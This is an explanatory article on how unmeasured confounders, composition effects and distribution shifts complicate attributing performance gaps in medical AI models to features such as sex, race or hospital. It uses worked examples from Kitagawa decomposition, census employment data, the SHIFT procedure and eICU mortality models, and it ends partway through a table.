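# Unmeasured confounders and the attribution of performance changes to one feature in medical AI evaluation

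## Why a performance difference may not come from the feature that defines the groups

Hospitals use machine-learning models to read scans, flag patients at risk and predict how an illness will turn out. Evaluators test these models on the records of past patients whose outcomes are known, and they usually report performance separately by sex, age, racial group or the hospital that supplied the data. The results often differ between groups, and many evaluators treat the difference as evidence that the model serves one group badly. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice as common in healthcare.

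Patients who differ in sex or hospital usually differ in other ways too. Their disease may be further along, they may have other illnesses, or a doctor may have ordered the scan for a different reason. Any of these differences can make a patient easier or harder to classify, and evaluation datasets often don't record them. The *shifted feature* is the recorded variable that differs between the groups and that somebody proposes as the cause of the performance change. An *unmeasured factor* is a variable that affects how well the model performs, differs between the groups and is missing from the evaluation data. Epidemiologists have worked on this kind of problem for decades, but software for evaluating AI models does not always deal with it. For example, *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across patient subgroups, leaves separating different causal factors to future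 work.

### Two worlds with the same results

Suppose a model detects 90% of advanced cases of a disease and 60% of early cases, in men and women alike. Among patients with the disease, 70% of the men and 40% of the women are at the advanced stage, and the rest are at the early stage. The model's *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the disease that it classifies as positive, is then 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81% in men and 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72% in women. The nine-point gap comes entirely from the difference in disease stage between the sexes.

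In a different case, half of the diseased patients of each sex are at the advanced stage, but the model detects 92% of advanced and 70% of early disease in men, and 84% of advanced and 60% of early disease in women. The averages are again 81% for men and 72% for women.

| | Share advanced | Advanced cases detected | Early cases detected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world, men | 70% | 90% | 60% | 81% |
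| First world, women | 40% | 90% | 60% | 72% |
| Second world, men | 50% | 92% | 70% | 81% |
| Second world, women | 50% | 84% | 60% | 72% |

An evaluator who knows each patient's sex, true diagnosis and model result, but not the disease stage, cannot tell which of these scenarios is true. Adding more patients would narrow the confidence intervals around 81% and 72% but would not help distinguish the scenarios. Recording another variable, such as tumour size, would help only to the extent that it indicates stage.

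Researchers who study diagnostic tests call this mechanism the *spectrum effect*. Ransohoff and Feinstein described it in 1978, and *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why it arises. Every test has some error, which matters most for people close to the line between ill and well. Patients with advanced disease are further from that line. Similarly, a pregnancy test would look better in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are in the very first weeks of pregnancy. Usher-Smith and her co-authors also simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. Sensitivity was 85% when people's true values formed a single bell curve, with many of them near the line, and 98% when the ill and the well formed two separate humps.

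Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, analysed 1,781 women who had a smear test for cervical cancer followed by a reference examination. The smear detected 70% of cases among women screened routinely and 93% among women referred after an earlier abnormal smear. Part of that gap seems to have arisen because the people reading the slides in routine conditions knew the women's clinical history. When pathologists read the slides blind, the figures were 75% and 89%.

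The same women provide a small example of a group label that reflects other factors. The smear correctly cleared 91% of the healthy women of European origin and 81% of the other healthy women, and in an analysis of origin alone, its association with accuracy was highly significant. Once Elie and Coste accounted for human papillomavirus infection, age and type of clinic, origin dropped out of the statistical model, as did smoking and education. Only 158 of the women were not of European origin, so this is weak evidence that origin has no effect of its own, but it is a good reason not to treat the raw ten-point gap as the effect of origin.

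### Splitting the gap

Let s be the shifted feature, with s = 1 for women and s = 0 for men, and let u be the unmeasured factor. Write m(s,u) for the model's mean performance among patients with those values, and P(u|s) for the share of group s that has value u. Performance here can be anything that one scores patient by patient and then averages. For sensitivity, one takes only the patients with the disease and scores 1 for each one the model catches and 0 for each one it misses. The overall performance in group s is

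M(s) = Σᵤ P(u|s) m(s,u)

To split the gap M(1) − M(0), add and subtract the quantity Σᵤ P(u|1) m(0,u). This is the sensitivity that the women would have if the model detected each stage as often as it does in men. Regrouping the terms gives

M(1) − M(0) = Σᵤ P(u|1) [m(1,u) − m(0,u)] + Σᵤ m(0,u) [P(u|1) − P(u|0)]

The first sum is the *feature effect*. It compares women with men who have the same value of u and averages the differences over the women's mix of stages. The second sum is the *composition effect*, which changes the mix of stages while keeping the men's detection rates fixed. In the first world, the feature effect is zero because the bracket is zero at both stages, and the composition effect is 90 × (0.4 − 0.7) + 60 × (0.6 − 0.3) = −9 points. In the second world, the composition effect is zero because the mixes are equal, and the feature effect is 0.5 × (84 − 92) + 0.5 × (60 −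 70) = −9 points.

The first sum measures the effect of sex only if u contains everything relevant that differs between the groups. An evaluator who records stage but not, say, body weight will attribute any effect of body weight to sex. The formula also requires the groups to overlap in u. If some women have a form of the disease that no man in the data has, m(0,u) is undefined for them, and the comparison has to leave those women out.

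The algebra comes from demography, where Evelyn Kitagawa published it in 1955 to work out how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from their ages and how much from their death rates at each age. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that her method is a special case of the regression technique economists use to decompose wage gaps.

In Kitagawa's method and its successors, the answer depends on which group supplies the weights. Suppose the men are the same as in the first world and 40% of the diseased women are still at the advanced stage, but the model now detects 75% of the women's advanced cases and 70% of their early ones. Its overall detection rate for women is again 72%. With the women's mix as weights, the feature effect is 0.4 × (75 − 90) + 0.6 × (70 − 60) = 0, so composition accounts for the whole 9-point gap. With the men's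 mix as weights (and the women's detection rates in the composition term), the feature effect is 0.7 × (75 − 90) + 0.3 × (70 − 60) = −7.5 points, and composition accounts for only −1.5.

Both calculations are correct. One estimates how the women in the data would fare if the model detected each stage as it does in men, and the other estimates how the men would fare if it detected each stage as it does in women. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) shows that when the groups are treated and untreated people, the two versions are the average effect on the treated and the average effect on the untreated. Kitagawa used the average of both groups' weights, which here gives −3.75 for the feature and −5.25 for composition. This convention is reasonable, but it doesn't show how far apart the two answers were.

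The choice of weights can reverse a conclusion. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) gives the example of two hospitals with different death rates, where the patients' risk factors may appear to widen the gap under one choice and narrow it under the other. This reversal seems to happen much more often with flexible nonlinear models than with plain linear regression. Computing the split both ways takes little work, and an evaluator who reports only one version should say which.

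Even a split that comes out the same both ways is only arithmetic and does not show what caused the difference. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease*, which applied Kitagawa's method to deaths of women and men in the United States, warns that the result identifies no biological or clinical mechanism. A difference between women's and men's death rates at a given age could still come from catheter use, time spent in institutions or the way doctors fill in death certificates.

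### How the groups come to differ

Why men and women have different mixes of stages is a causal question, and the formula has nothing in it about causes. A *causal graph* is a diagram whose arrows state which variables directly affect which others. Three small graphs cover much of what happens in medical data:

```
Confounder:  hospital ← severity → model's result

Mediator:    race → access to care → stage → model's result

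Selection:   sex → presence in the dataset ← stage → model's result
```

Each diagram may also contain a direct arrow from the shifted feature to the model's result. If u includes the right factors, the feature effect measures the direct effect that arrow represents.

In the confounder graph, ambulances take the sickest patients to a specialist centre, so severity affects both which hospital a patient goes to and how easily the model classifies them. A comparison of the hospitals therefore reflects differences in severity, even though moving a given patient from one hospital to the other would not change how well the model classifies that patient. The textbook definition of a confounder, given in *Regression adjustment for causal inference* (Ho, 2025), is a common cause of this kind. That definition is a little narrow for features like sex, which no disease can cause, so *unmeasured confounder*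 here means any unmeasured factor that is not a consequence of the shifted feature.

A *mediator* is a variable through which the shifted feature acts. Where racial discrimination keeps people away from clinics, they arrive with disease at a later stage, and the model's sensitivity changes with stage. Race then affects the model's performance through disease stage. An evaluator who compares patients at the same stage will miss this effect.

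Selection into a dataset can create an association between the feature and another factor even when there is no causal link between them. Suppose 700 men and 700 women in a region have the disease, and in each sex 280 cases are advanced and 420 are early. A screening programme scans all the women, but men are scanned only if they have symptoms, which includes all 280 advanced cases but only 120 of the early ones. The dataset then contains 400 diseased men, 70% of them with advanced disease, and 700 diseased women, 40% of them with advanced disease, as in the first world. If the hospital had scanned every man, sensitivity would have been 72% in both sexes. Statisticians call this *collider bias* because, in a causal diagram, arrows from sex and disease stage meet at the variable that determines who enters the dataset.

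*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives an example from dermatology, where patients have a biopsy only if a visual examination raises suspicion. A dataset of biopsy-confirmed diagnoses therefore does not represent skin lesions in general. According to the paper, selection that depends only on the image preserves the relation between image and diagnosis. If selection depends on both the image and the diagnosis, the dataset can contain associations that do not exist in the population, and correcting for them requires assumptions about how the selection worked. Pfohl and colleagues reach a similar result for comparisons between groups. When selection depends on both the outcome and group membership, a model that predicts as well as possible for each group in the selected data may not do so in the full population.

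The data usually don't show which causal graph applies. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) present six medical examples in three pairs, and the two causal structures in each pair look the same in observational data. In one pair, the disease looks different on scans of different groups. In the breast cancer example, the difference between men and women comes from natural differences in tissue density. In the ultrasound example, it comes from referral policy, because doctors in one place send patients for a scan at a later stage than doctors in another. A statistician with only the images and labels could not tell which kind of cause was responsible. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) conclude more generally that every measure of bias rests on causal assumptions, which have to come from people who know how the hospital collected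 its data.

### What counts as an effect of race or of age

In the mediator graph, race affects access to care, and access affects stage. Whether the part of the gap that runs through stage counts as an effect of race depends on the question being asked, so more data cannot settle it. Someone who asks whether Black patients in this city get worse service from the model will include that part. A developer who wants to know whether the model reads an image differently because the patient is Black will exclude it by comparing patients at the same stage. In the formula, the developer wants only the feature effect, while the other person wants both sums, because in this graph race also causes the difference in composition.

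Health researchers have argued over this for years in studies of race and socioeconomic position. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* reports Kaufman and Cooper's view that a person's race is fixed before anyone measures their income or health, so in a racially stratified society both are affected by race, and adjusting for them removes part of the effect being studied. Socioeconomic position at birth may be a confounder because of what happened to earlier generations, while socioeconomic position in adulthood looks more like a mediator. Ho recommends adjusting for confounders but not mediators, which is sound advice for estimating the total effect but requires knowing which variables are which.

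Age has the same ambiguity but is less charged. An 80-year-old has had more time than a 40-year-old to develop other illnesses, which may make a scan harder to read. An evaluator can ask how well the model performs on 80-year-olds in general, or on 80-year-olds who are as healthy as 40-year-olds, a small and rather unusual group. Both questions are legitimate, and "the effect of age" could refer to either. The phrase has a definite meaning only once the evaluator has listed which consequences of age it includes.

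### Shifts, thresholds and metrics

Machine-learning researchers usually describe differences between groups or hospitals in terms of the recorded inputs X and the outcome Y. In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of the inputs changes but the outcome still depends on them in the same way. In an *outcome shift*, the way the outcome depends on the recorded inputs changes.

Whether an evaluator sees a covariate shift or an outcome shift can depend on what the hospital recorded. Suppose a model predicts readmission from age and diagnosis. At any given age and diagnosis, the risk is 10% for patients who live with family and 30% for those who live alone. A quarter of patients live alone in hospital A, and three quarters do in hospital B. Patients with identical records then have a risk of 15% in A and 25% in B, which is an outcome shift. If the records also showed who lives alone, the same patients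 would present a covariate shift instead. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) lists unrecorded confounders among the causes of a changed relation between inputs and outcome.

The *false positive rate* is the share of patients without the condition whom the model calls positive. Like sensitivity, it depends on a cut-off, because most models produce a score and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as positive. A *shared threshold* is one cut-off that applies to all groups. The *AUC*, or AUROC, is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. It does not depend on a cut-off, but it too changes with the mix of patients.

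Even a model whose risk predictions are as accurate as possible can perform very differently across groups when the same threshold applies to all of them. Suppose every patient has a true risk of either 60% or 20%, and the model predicts that risk exactly and flags patients above 50%. In a group of 1,000 where half are at high risk, 400 people will have the condition, and the model will flag 300 of them, a sensitivity of 75%. It will also flag 200 of the 600 people without the condition, a false positive rate of 33%. In another group of 1,000, where only 200 are at high risk, 280 people will have the condition and the model will flag 120 of them, so sensitivity falls to 43% and the false positive rate to 11%. Pfohl and colleagues prove more generally that the best possible prediction does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of the causal structures they study.

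### Why the cause matters for the remedy

If the model does as well in women as in men at each stage of disease, retraining it on more women would do little to close the sensitivity gap. Women's lower overall sensitivity might even reflect good care, if it means that they are scanned earlier in the disease. A lower threshold for women could raise their sensitivity to 81%, but it would also cause more false alarms among healthy women and treat early disease differently in women and men. If the model instead misses more women than men at each stage, retraining or a separate threshold would target the actual problem.

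*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional sepsis model that loses accuracy when it moves to a second hospital. The investigators notice that the inputs have a different distribution there, so they reweight the data, counting some patients more than others to make the distributions match. This hardly helps, because the second hospital uses different monitoring equipment that would produce different readings for the same patient. The correct remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

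Cai and colleagues similarly match remedies to types of shift. If the new population merely contains more of the patients on whom the model performs poorly, reweighting the training data may be enough. If it includes kinds of patients the model has never seen, developers need new data. If the outcome depends on the inputs in a different way, developers may need fresh labels from the new population, or they can look for an additional variable that makes the relationship the same in both populations. When the cause is an unmeasured factor, they need to look for such a variable, and they have to guess what it is before they can collect it.

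## Census predictions with education removed: what a missing variable looks like in the data

Cai and colleagues used 2018 US census data to train a model that predicts whether a person has a job. They withheld everyone's level of education, which affects employment, so they knew which variable was missing. They trained the model on people in West Virginia and tested it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Its predictions were correct for 70% of people in a separate West Virginia sample and 61% of people in Maryland.

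The state is the shifted feature here, and education is the unmeasured factor. Education could be a confounder, if graduates move to Maryland for work, or a mediator, if Maryland's schools send more people to university. The example is not medical, but hospital data rarely allow this kind of check because nobody knows in advance which variables are missing.

### Dividing up the lost accuracy

Let x be everything the model knows about a person, such as age, sex and marital status. Write e₀(x) for the model's error rate among West Virginians with record x, and e₁(x) for its error rate among Marylanders with the same record. E₀ and E₁ are averages over the records found in each state. The usual two-way decomposition splits the rise in errors like this:

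E₁[e₁] − E₀[e₀] = (E₁[e₀] − E₀[e₀]) + E₁[e₁ − e₀]

This is Kitagawa's algebra again, with x in place of u. The bracketed part is the contribution of covariate shift, and the last term is the contribution of outcome shift.

Some records in Maryland have few or no counterparts in West Virginia, so Cai and colleagues compare the states on a *shared distribution*, an artificial population in which a record is common only if it is common in both states. If record x has shares p(x) and q(x) in the two states, its share in the artificial population is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). For example, suppose 60% of people in one state are under 40, 40% are 40 to 64, and nobody is older, while the shares in the other state are 20%, 40% and 40%. The shared distribution is then 43% under 40 and 57% aged 40 to 64, with nobody older.

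To apply this to real records, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to guess which state a person lives in. Each West Virginian counts in proportion to the estimated probability that they are a Marylander, and the other way round, after an adjustment for sample size. People whose records clearly belong to one state therefore count for little. With E_S as the average over the shared distribution, the rise in errors becomes

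(E_S[e₀] − E₀[e₀]) + E_S[e₁ − e₀] + (E₁[e₁] − E_S[e₁])

| What changes | What stays fixed | Accuracy lost (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of records, from West Virginia's to the shared one | West Virginia's error rates | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Error rates, from West Virginia's to Maryland's (outcome shift) | The shared mix | 6.29 | 0.97 |
| Mix of records, from the shared one to Maryland's | Maryland's error rates | 1.35 | 0.68 |

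Outcome shift makes up three quarters of the total. Cai and colleagues tried other formulas for the shared distribution, and their conclusions changed little. They also tested the method on a case that should have no outcome shift, by training a model only on people aged 25 or under and applying it to the general population. The decomposition assigned 17.2 points to records that were rare or absent in training and almost exactly zero to outcome shift.

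The method can compare only two datasets at a time, and the performance measure must be an average over individuals. This rules out the AUC, which compares pairs of patients.

The 6.29 points are not a feature effect, because people in the two states who have the same record can still differ in education.

### How averaging over education produces an outcome shift

Let u be education, and write P₀(u|x) and P₁(u|x) for its distribution among people with record x in West Virginia and Maryland. Suppose that people with the same record and the same education are equally likely to have a job in either state. The probability of having a job given only the record is an average over education, and the difference between the states is

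P₁(job|x) − P₀(job|x) = Σᵤ P(job|x,u) [P₁(u|x) − P₀(u|x)]

This is a composition effect among people with identical records, as in the earlier readmission example with patients who live alone. It is zero if education makes no difference to their employment or if they are equally educated in both states, and generally nonzero otherwise. The same algebra applies to the error rate, because the model makes the same prediction for everyone with record x.

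Suppose that, in both West Virginia and Maryland, 70% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates with a given record have jobs. In West Virginia, 20% of people with this record are graduates, so 46% have jobs. A model trained there predicts that people with this record are out of work, and it is right 54% of the time. In Maryland, 60% are graduates and 58% have jobs, so the same prediction is right only 42% of the time. The decomposition would assign the entire 12-point drop in accuracy to outcome shift, although education has the same effect on employment in both states.

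The relevant quantity is the distribution of education among people with the same record, P(u|x). By Bayes' rule, P(u|x) is proportional to P(x|u)P(u), so a change in the overall share of graduates, P(u), usually changes it unless the record already reveals the person's education. P(u|x) can also change when P(u) doesn't. Two states might have the same share of graduates, but the graduates might be mostly young in one state and mostly old in the other. A model given people's ages but not their education would then encounter an outcome shift, and an evaluator who compared only the statewide shares would miss the reason.

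Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) give another medical example in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*. Obesity generally predicts heart disease, but smokers tend to be thinner and have more heart disease. A model that knows patients' weight but not whether they smoke may therefore fail in a drug rehabilitation centre. The paper also states that extra variables remove the outcome shift only if, once an analyst knows them and the recorded inputs, learning which population a person came from gives no further information about the outcome.

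Cai and colleagues show how much the choice of inputs can matter with two networks that classify land use from satellite images. Both lost about 7 points of accuracy on images from later years. The analyses of the two networks used the same images but different features to describe them. The decomposition attributed practically none of the loss to outcome shift for a conventionally trained network, but 5.3 points for a network trained to produce internal features that look alike in old and new images.

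### Adding the missing variable

When Cai and colleagues trained a new model on West Virginians with education included, it correctly predicted employment for 70% of people in Maryland, up from 61%. They write that it also performed well in West Virginia but give no figure, and they do not repeat the decomposition. The nine-point gain is therefore hard to interpret, because education helps to predict employment even without a distribution shift.

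In the invented example, a model with education as an input would predict that graduates work and others don't. It would be right 62% of the time in West Virginia and 66% in Maryland, a gain of 8 points in the state where the model was trained and 24 points in the other. The 8-point gain has nothing to do with the shift. In the real data, a second decomposition with education among the inputs would show how much of the 6.29 points remained. Some might well remain, since the two states also have different kinds of jobs.

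Adding a missing variable can also be a mistake. In *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) study models that infer a disease from a measurement such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Body mass index affects both the ECG and the risk of an enlarged left ventricle. If two populations differ only in body mass index, the probability of disease given both the ECG and the index is the same in each population, but the probability given the ECG alone generally differs.

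Blaas and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which a high reading indicated disease in one type of patient and health in the other. The second type made up 40% of the training population. A predictor that used only the reading became worse than guessing once the second type made up more than 80% of the population, while a predictor that also used the patient's type did as well as possible throughout. In another simulation, the extra variable was correlated with the disease but did not cause it, and the correlation changed between populations. Including that variable could make the predictor less robust. Whether to add an available variable therefore depends on the causal graph.

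### A worse model or a harder population

A model may do badly at a new site because it has learned the wrong relationship for that site, or because the outcome there is harder to predict from the same inputs. Blaas and colleagues separate these causes by comparing the transferred predictor with an *oracle*, the best possible predictor for the new population using the same inputs. The performance gap between the two is the loss due to the shift. Changes in the oracle's performance reflect how hard the outcome is to predict in that population.

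In the example with 60% graduates in Maryland, an oracle without access to education would predict that people with this record have jobs and would be right 58% of the time. The West Virginia model is right 42% of the time, 16 points below the best possible accuracy. The Marylanders are slightly easier to predict than the West Virginians, for whom the best possible accuracy was 54%.

Suppose instead that only a third of the Marylanders with this record are graduates. Exactly half of all Marylanders with this record have jobs, and the West Virginia model is right 50% of the time. That is 4 points lower than in West Virginia, but no model with the same inputs could do better, so retraining on Maryland data would not help for these people. Recording their education would raise accuracy to 63%. Unrecorded education produces an outcome shift in both cases. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs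 enough labelled data from the new site to train a good model there, but Cai and colleagues designed their decomposition for situations where such data are scarce.

### Outcome shift from other causes

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, describe what happens when the distribution of an unrecorded variable U changes. If U affects only the inputs, and the inputs then affect the outcome, the change produces only a covariate shift. If U affects both the inputs and the outcome, the change can alter the distribution of the inputs, the frequency of the outcome and the relationship between inputs and outcome all at once, even if the joint distribution of inputs and outcome at each value of U stays fixed. They call any such U a hidden confounder, whether or not it is a consequence of the feature that defines the groups. They also prove, under their assumptions, that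 adding variables that carry information about U reduces the outcome shift.

Reddy and colleagues then looked for these changes in eight benchmark datasets, including ones on hospital readmission, diabetes and hypertension. They found all of them in every dataset and took this as a sign of hidden confounding. In the theory, hidden confounding produces these changes, but other things can produce them too. Two hospitals that admit different patients and define readmission differently would show the same changes without any hidden characteristic of the patients. The paper also measures outcome shift as the information that a patient's origin adds about the outcome once the inputs are known, and reports 2.03 for readmission. For a yes-or-no outcome this quantity cannot exceed one bit, so something in the estimate must be wrong.

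The inference would hold if U could stand for anything that differs between sites, including rules and definitions. Reddy and colleagues come close to this broad definition when they suggest state economic policy as a hidden confounder in food stamp data. But if U has a single value in each state, "U changed" means only that the states differ, and adding U to the model amounts to adding each person's state as a variable.

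Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, list omitted variables as one possible source of outcome shift, alongside real differences in how a variable affects the outcome, differences in measurement error and different definitions of the outcome. The employment rates of 46% and 58% in the invented example could come from two surveys, only one of which counts a few hours of paid work as a job. In hospitals, one site may count only readmissions to its own wards, while another counts readmissions anywhere. Differences in treatment can also shift the outcome. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a hospital schedules extra follow-up for heart failure patients with particular diagnoses, such as kidney failure, which would change their risk of readmission without changing the model's inputs.

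To choose between these explanations, an evaluator needs other information, such as the definition of the outcome, the treatment protocols and the code that extracted the data.

### Testing subgroups and recorded variables

Overall accuracy can also hide larger declines in subgroups, so a model that loses two points overall may have lost fifteen in one kind of patient. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a procedure called SHIFT, which first tests whether any sizeable subgroup has had a large decline in performance and then tests whether a shift in a few recorded variables can explain it. Users choose a minimum subgroup size ε and a tolerance τ, the largest decline they consider negligible.

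The first stage tests two null hypotheses. Each says that, in every subgroup A that makes up at least a share ε of both datasets, one type of shift adds no more than τ to the error rate:

```
Covariate shift:  E₁[e₀ | A] − E₀[e₀ | A] ≤ τ
Outcome shift:    E₁[e₁ − e₀ | A] ≤ τ
```

Checking every possible subgroup is impossible, so the procedure splits the data, using one part to find a subgroup that seems badly affected and the other to test whether the loss there exceeds τ. If it does, the procedure rejects the null hypothesis and moves to the second stage for that type of shift.

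The second stage takes a small set k of recorded variables and constructs a hypothetical shift that involves only those. For covariate shift, the variables in k take their distribution from the new site, and the other variables depend on them as they did at the old site. For outcome shift, a person's new risk may depend only on their old risk and the variables in k. Let E_k be the average over the hypothetical population and e_k the error rate under the hypothetical risks. The null hypotheses now say that the hypothetical shift leaves no more than τ unexplained in any subgroup:

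```
Covariate shift:  E₁[e₀ | A] − E_k[e₀ | A] ≤ τ
Outcome shift:    E₁[e₁ − e_k | A] ≤ τ
```

SHIFT rules out the candidate if the test in this stage rejects. Otherwise, it flags the variables as a possible explanation for a person to investigate.

### Insurance in two states

Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicts whether a person has public health insurance. They trained the model on census data from Nebraska and tested it in Louisiana, where its accuracy was 13.7 points lower. With the tolerance and the minimum subgroup size set at 5%, the first stage found harmful shifts of both types. The subgroup from the outcome test contained about half of the people in Louisiana, and accuracy in that subgroup fell by 19.4 points. Singh and colleagues had sorted the 34 variables into five categories, and SHIFT flagged demographics as a possible explanation for both types of shift.

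They then corrected the model only for the affected subgroup, using its original predictions and the demographic variables. The overall AUC rose from 0.692 to 0.748, compared with 0.730 when they retrained the model on all variables for everyone. The confidence intervals of the two updated models overlap, so the advantage of the targeted correction is uncertain.

Feng and colleagues, whose method was the predecessor of SHIFT, had earlier studied the same task in the same two states. Accuracy fell from 84% to 66%, mostly because of outcome shift, and income was by far the most important variable. They suggested that the cost of living might be the reason. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier analysis treated age, sex and race as background variables and left them out of its ranking, which used Shapley values (a way of dividing a total among contributors). But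 the results show that the variable an evaluator blames depends partly on how the analysis groups the variables.

The law may be a better explanation than either. Louisiana opened Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to many more adults in 2016, but Nebraska did so only in 2020. Singh and colleagues' data are from 2018, so two people with identical records could differ in eligibility because they lived in different states. Income and demographic variables would help identify the people the rules affected, but the cause would be the difference in state law, not a shift in any of those variables or a missing fact about the people themselves.

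### Readmission in two hospitals

The other case study concerns patients with heart failure. Singh and colleagues took a model trained at an academic hospital to predict readmission within 30 days and applied it at a safety-net hospital, which treats people regardless of their ability to pay. The datasets had 7,468 and 6,515 records with 27 variables. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 42% of the safety-net patients.

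For both types of shift, the top candidate was the patient's number of emergency department visits. Singh and colleagues mention an obvious clinical explanation, that patients of a safety-net hospital go to emergency departments for different reasons. But when they examined how the two hospitals had extracted the data, they found that the visit counts did not mean the same thing. After they corrected the extraction, the test for covariate shift no longer showed a significant loss in any subgroup. They report no corresponding result for outcome shift.

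SHIFT was useful here because it identified the right column. It could not show whether the patients or the extraction code differed, and an evaluator who accepted the clinical explanation would have had no reason to investigate further.

In Feng and colleagues' readmission study at one safety-net hospital, accuracy fell from 70% for general patients to 53% for heart failure patients, mainly because of covariate shift. The variables that contributed most were two groups of diagnoses related to drugs and mental health. Clinicians there found this plausible because more than 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

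### When every candidate fails, or one survives

If SHIFT rejects every candidate, a missing variable is only one possible explanation. Singh and colleagues rightly recommend looking for others, such as shifts that involve more variables. In principle, SHIFT can never reject the full set of recorded variables, because if k contains all of them, the hypothetical shift is the observed one. Rejecting every candidate therefore means that no small set on the list reproduces the pattern. The change may involve many variables together, or the hypothetical shifts may have the wrong form.

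A missing variable does not always lead to rejections. If the difference in education between West Virginia and Maryland were concentrated among young people, SHIFT might flag age. If education changed each person's chance of having a job by an amount that depended only on their original chance, every candidate for outcome shift would pass, because each allows for that kind of general adjustment. An unrecorded cause can therefore make all, one or none of the recorded variables appear responsible.

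Singh and colleagues prove that, in large samples, their procedure will wrongly discard the true shift at most 5% of the time if that shift is among the candidates. This does not guarantee that a candidate the procedure keeps is true. In small samples it keeps many false ones, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are likely to flag more sets of variables than necessary.

Suppose a false candidate explanation leaves 9 points of lost accuracy unexplained in a subgroup of 100 patients, and the tolerance is 2 points. The excess is 7 points, but the standard error is about 5, so a one-sided test at the 5% level would reject the explanation only if the excess were at least about 8 points. The false explanation therefore stays on the list. With 1,000 patients, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, and the test would almost certainly remove it.

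The first stage can also miss the problem when the sample is small. In simulations with 2,000 data points and an outcome shift that affected 7.8% of people, SHIFT detected the shift in only 56% of runs. Singh and colleagues advise setting a minimum subgroup size of at least 100 people. In a hospital with 500 labelled cases, that would mean ignoring any subgroup smaller than a fifth of the patients.

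## Reweighting hospital records to imitate a shift in one variable

SHIFT lists variables that might explain a loss of performance but does not estimate how much of the loss each one explains. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) estimates those amounts by reweighting the original hospital's records so that one variable takes the distribution it has in the new hospital while the others keep their old relationships. Other researchers apply the same idea to a single hospital's records to predict what would happen if, for example, its doctors ordered more blood tests.

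Both uses have a problem because reweighting changes how much each patient counts as a whole. An evaluator who gives extra weight to older patients also gives extra weight to all their other characteristics, including those missing from the records.

### A mortality model moves from the Midwest to the South

Zhang and colleagues used data from eICU, a public database of 200,859 intensive-care records from 208 American hospitals. They took the four hospitals with the most records in the Midwest (10,056 records in total) and the four with the most in the South (7,836). They trained a model on Midwestern patients to predict death using age, sex, race, vital signs, laboratory results and whether the patient had come in for elective surgery. To imitate a hospital that has just started using the model, they limited themselves to 250 patients from the South.

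They measured performance with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% adds 0.04 to the total if they survive and 0.64 if they die. The score also depends on how predictable the patients' outcomes are. If everyone in a group has a 10% risk of death and the model predicts exactly that, the score is 0.09, but if everyone has a 30% risk and the model predicts that correctly, the score is 0.21. A population with more older patients can therefore have a worse Brier score even if the predicted risks are correct.

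Earlier work had found only small performance losses between these regions, so Zhang and colleagues made the difference larger by removing mostly older patients from the Midwestern data. They kept 67% of the training records, and patients under 63, the median age, were five times as likely as the others to be picked on each draw. If they drew the records without replacement, this would keep about 90% of the younger patients and 40% of the older ones. The Brier score was then 0.0366 higher in the South than in the Midwest, and the method attributed 0.0108 of the increase, or 29.5%, to age.

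### From a causal graph to a share for each variable

The decomposition in the census example had two parts, the inputs and the outcome given the inputs. Here it has one part for each node in the causal graph. The intensive-care graph has six nodes: age, demographics, elective surgery, vital signs, laboratory results and death. Each part, or *factor*, is the distribution of one variable given the variables with arrows into it. For example, one factor is the distribution of age, and another is the distribution of vital signs among patients of a given age and demographic group. The product of the factors is the distribution of complete patient records.

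The evaluator has to supply the causal graph because the data alone do not determine it. Suppose blood pressure is higher and kidney damage is more common at a new hospital. A change in blood pressure may explain both increases if high blood pressure causes the damage, but if the damage raises blood pressure, the explanation may be a change in the rate of kidney damage. A model's performance could drop by the same amount in either case. In a simulation where only the outcome's dependence on the input had changed, attribution using the correct graph assigned the whole loss to that factor, while attribution using a graph with the arrow reversed divided the loss between two factors.

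Given a graph, Zhang and colleagues treat the factors as players in a cooperative game. For any set C of factors, they construct a hybrid population in which the factors in C take their Southern form and the rest keep their Midwestern form. The value v(C) is the model's Brier score in that population minus its score in the Midwest. With six factors there are 64 such populations, only two of which are real.

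A simpler case has two factors, the distribution of age and the risk of death at each age. A model predicts a 10% risk for every patient under 63 and a 30% risk for everyone else, and these are the true risks in the Midwest. In the South, the younger patients' risk is also 10%, but the older patients' risk is 50%. Older patients make up 20% of patients in the Midwest and 50% in the South.

| Age distribution | Risk of death at each age | Brier score | Increase |
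|---|---|---|---|
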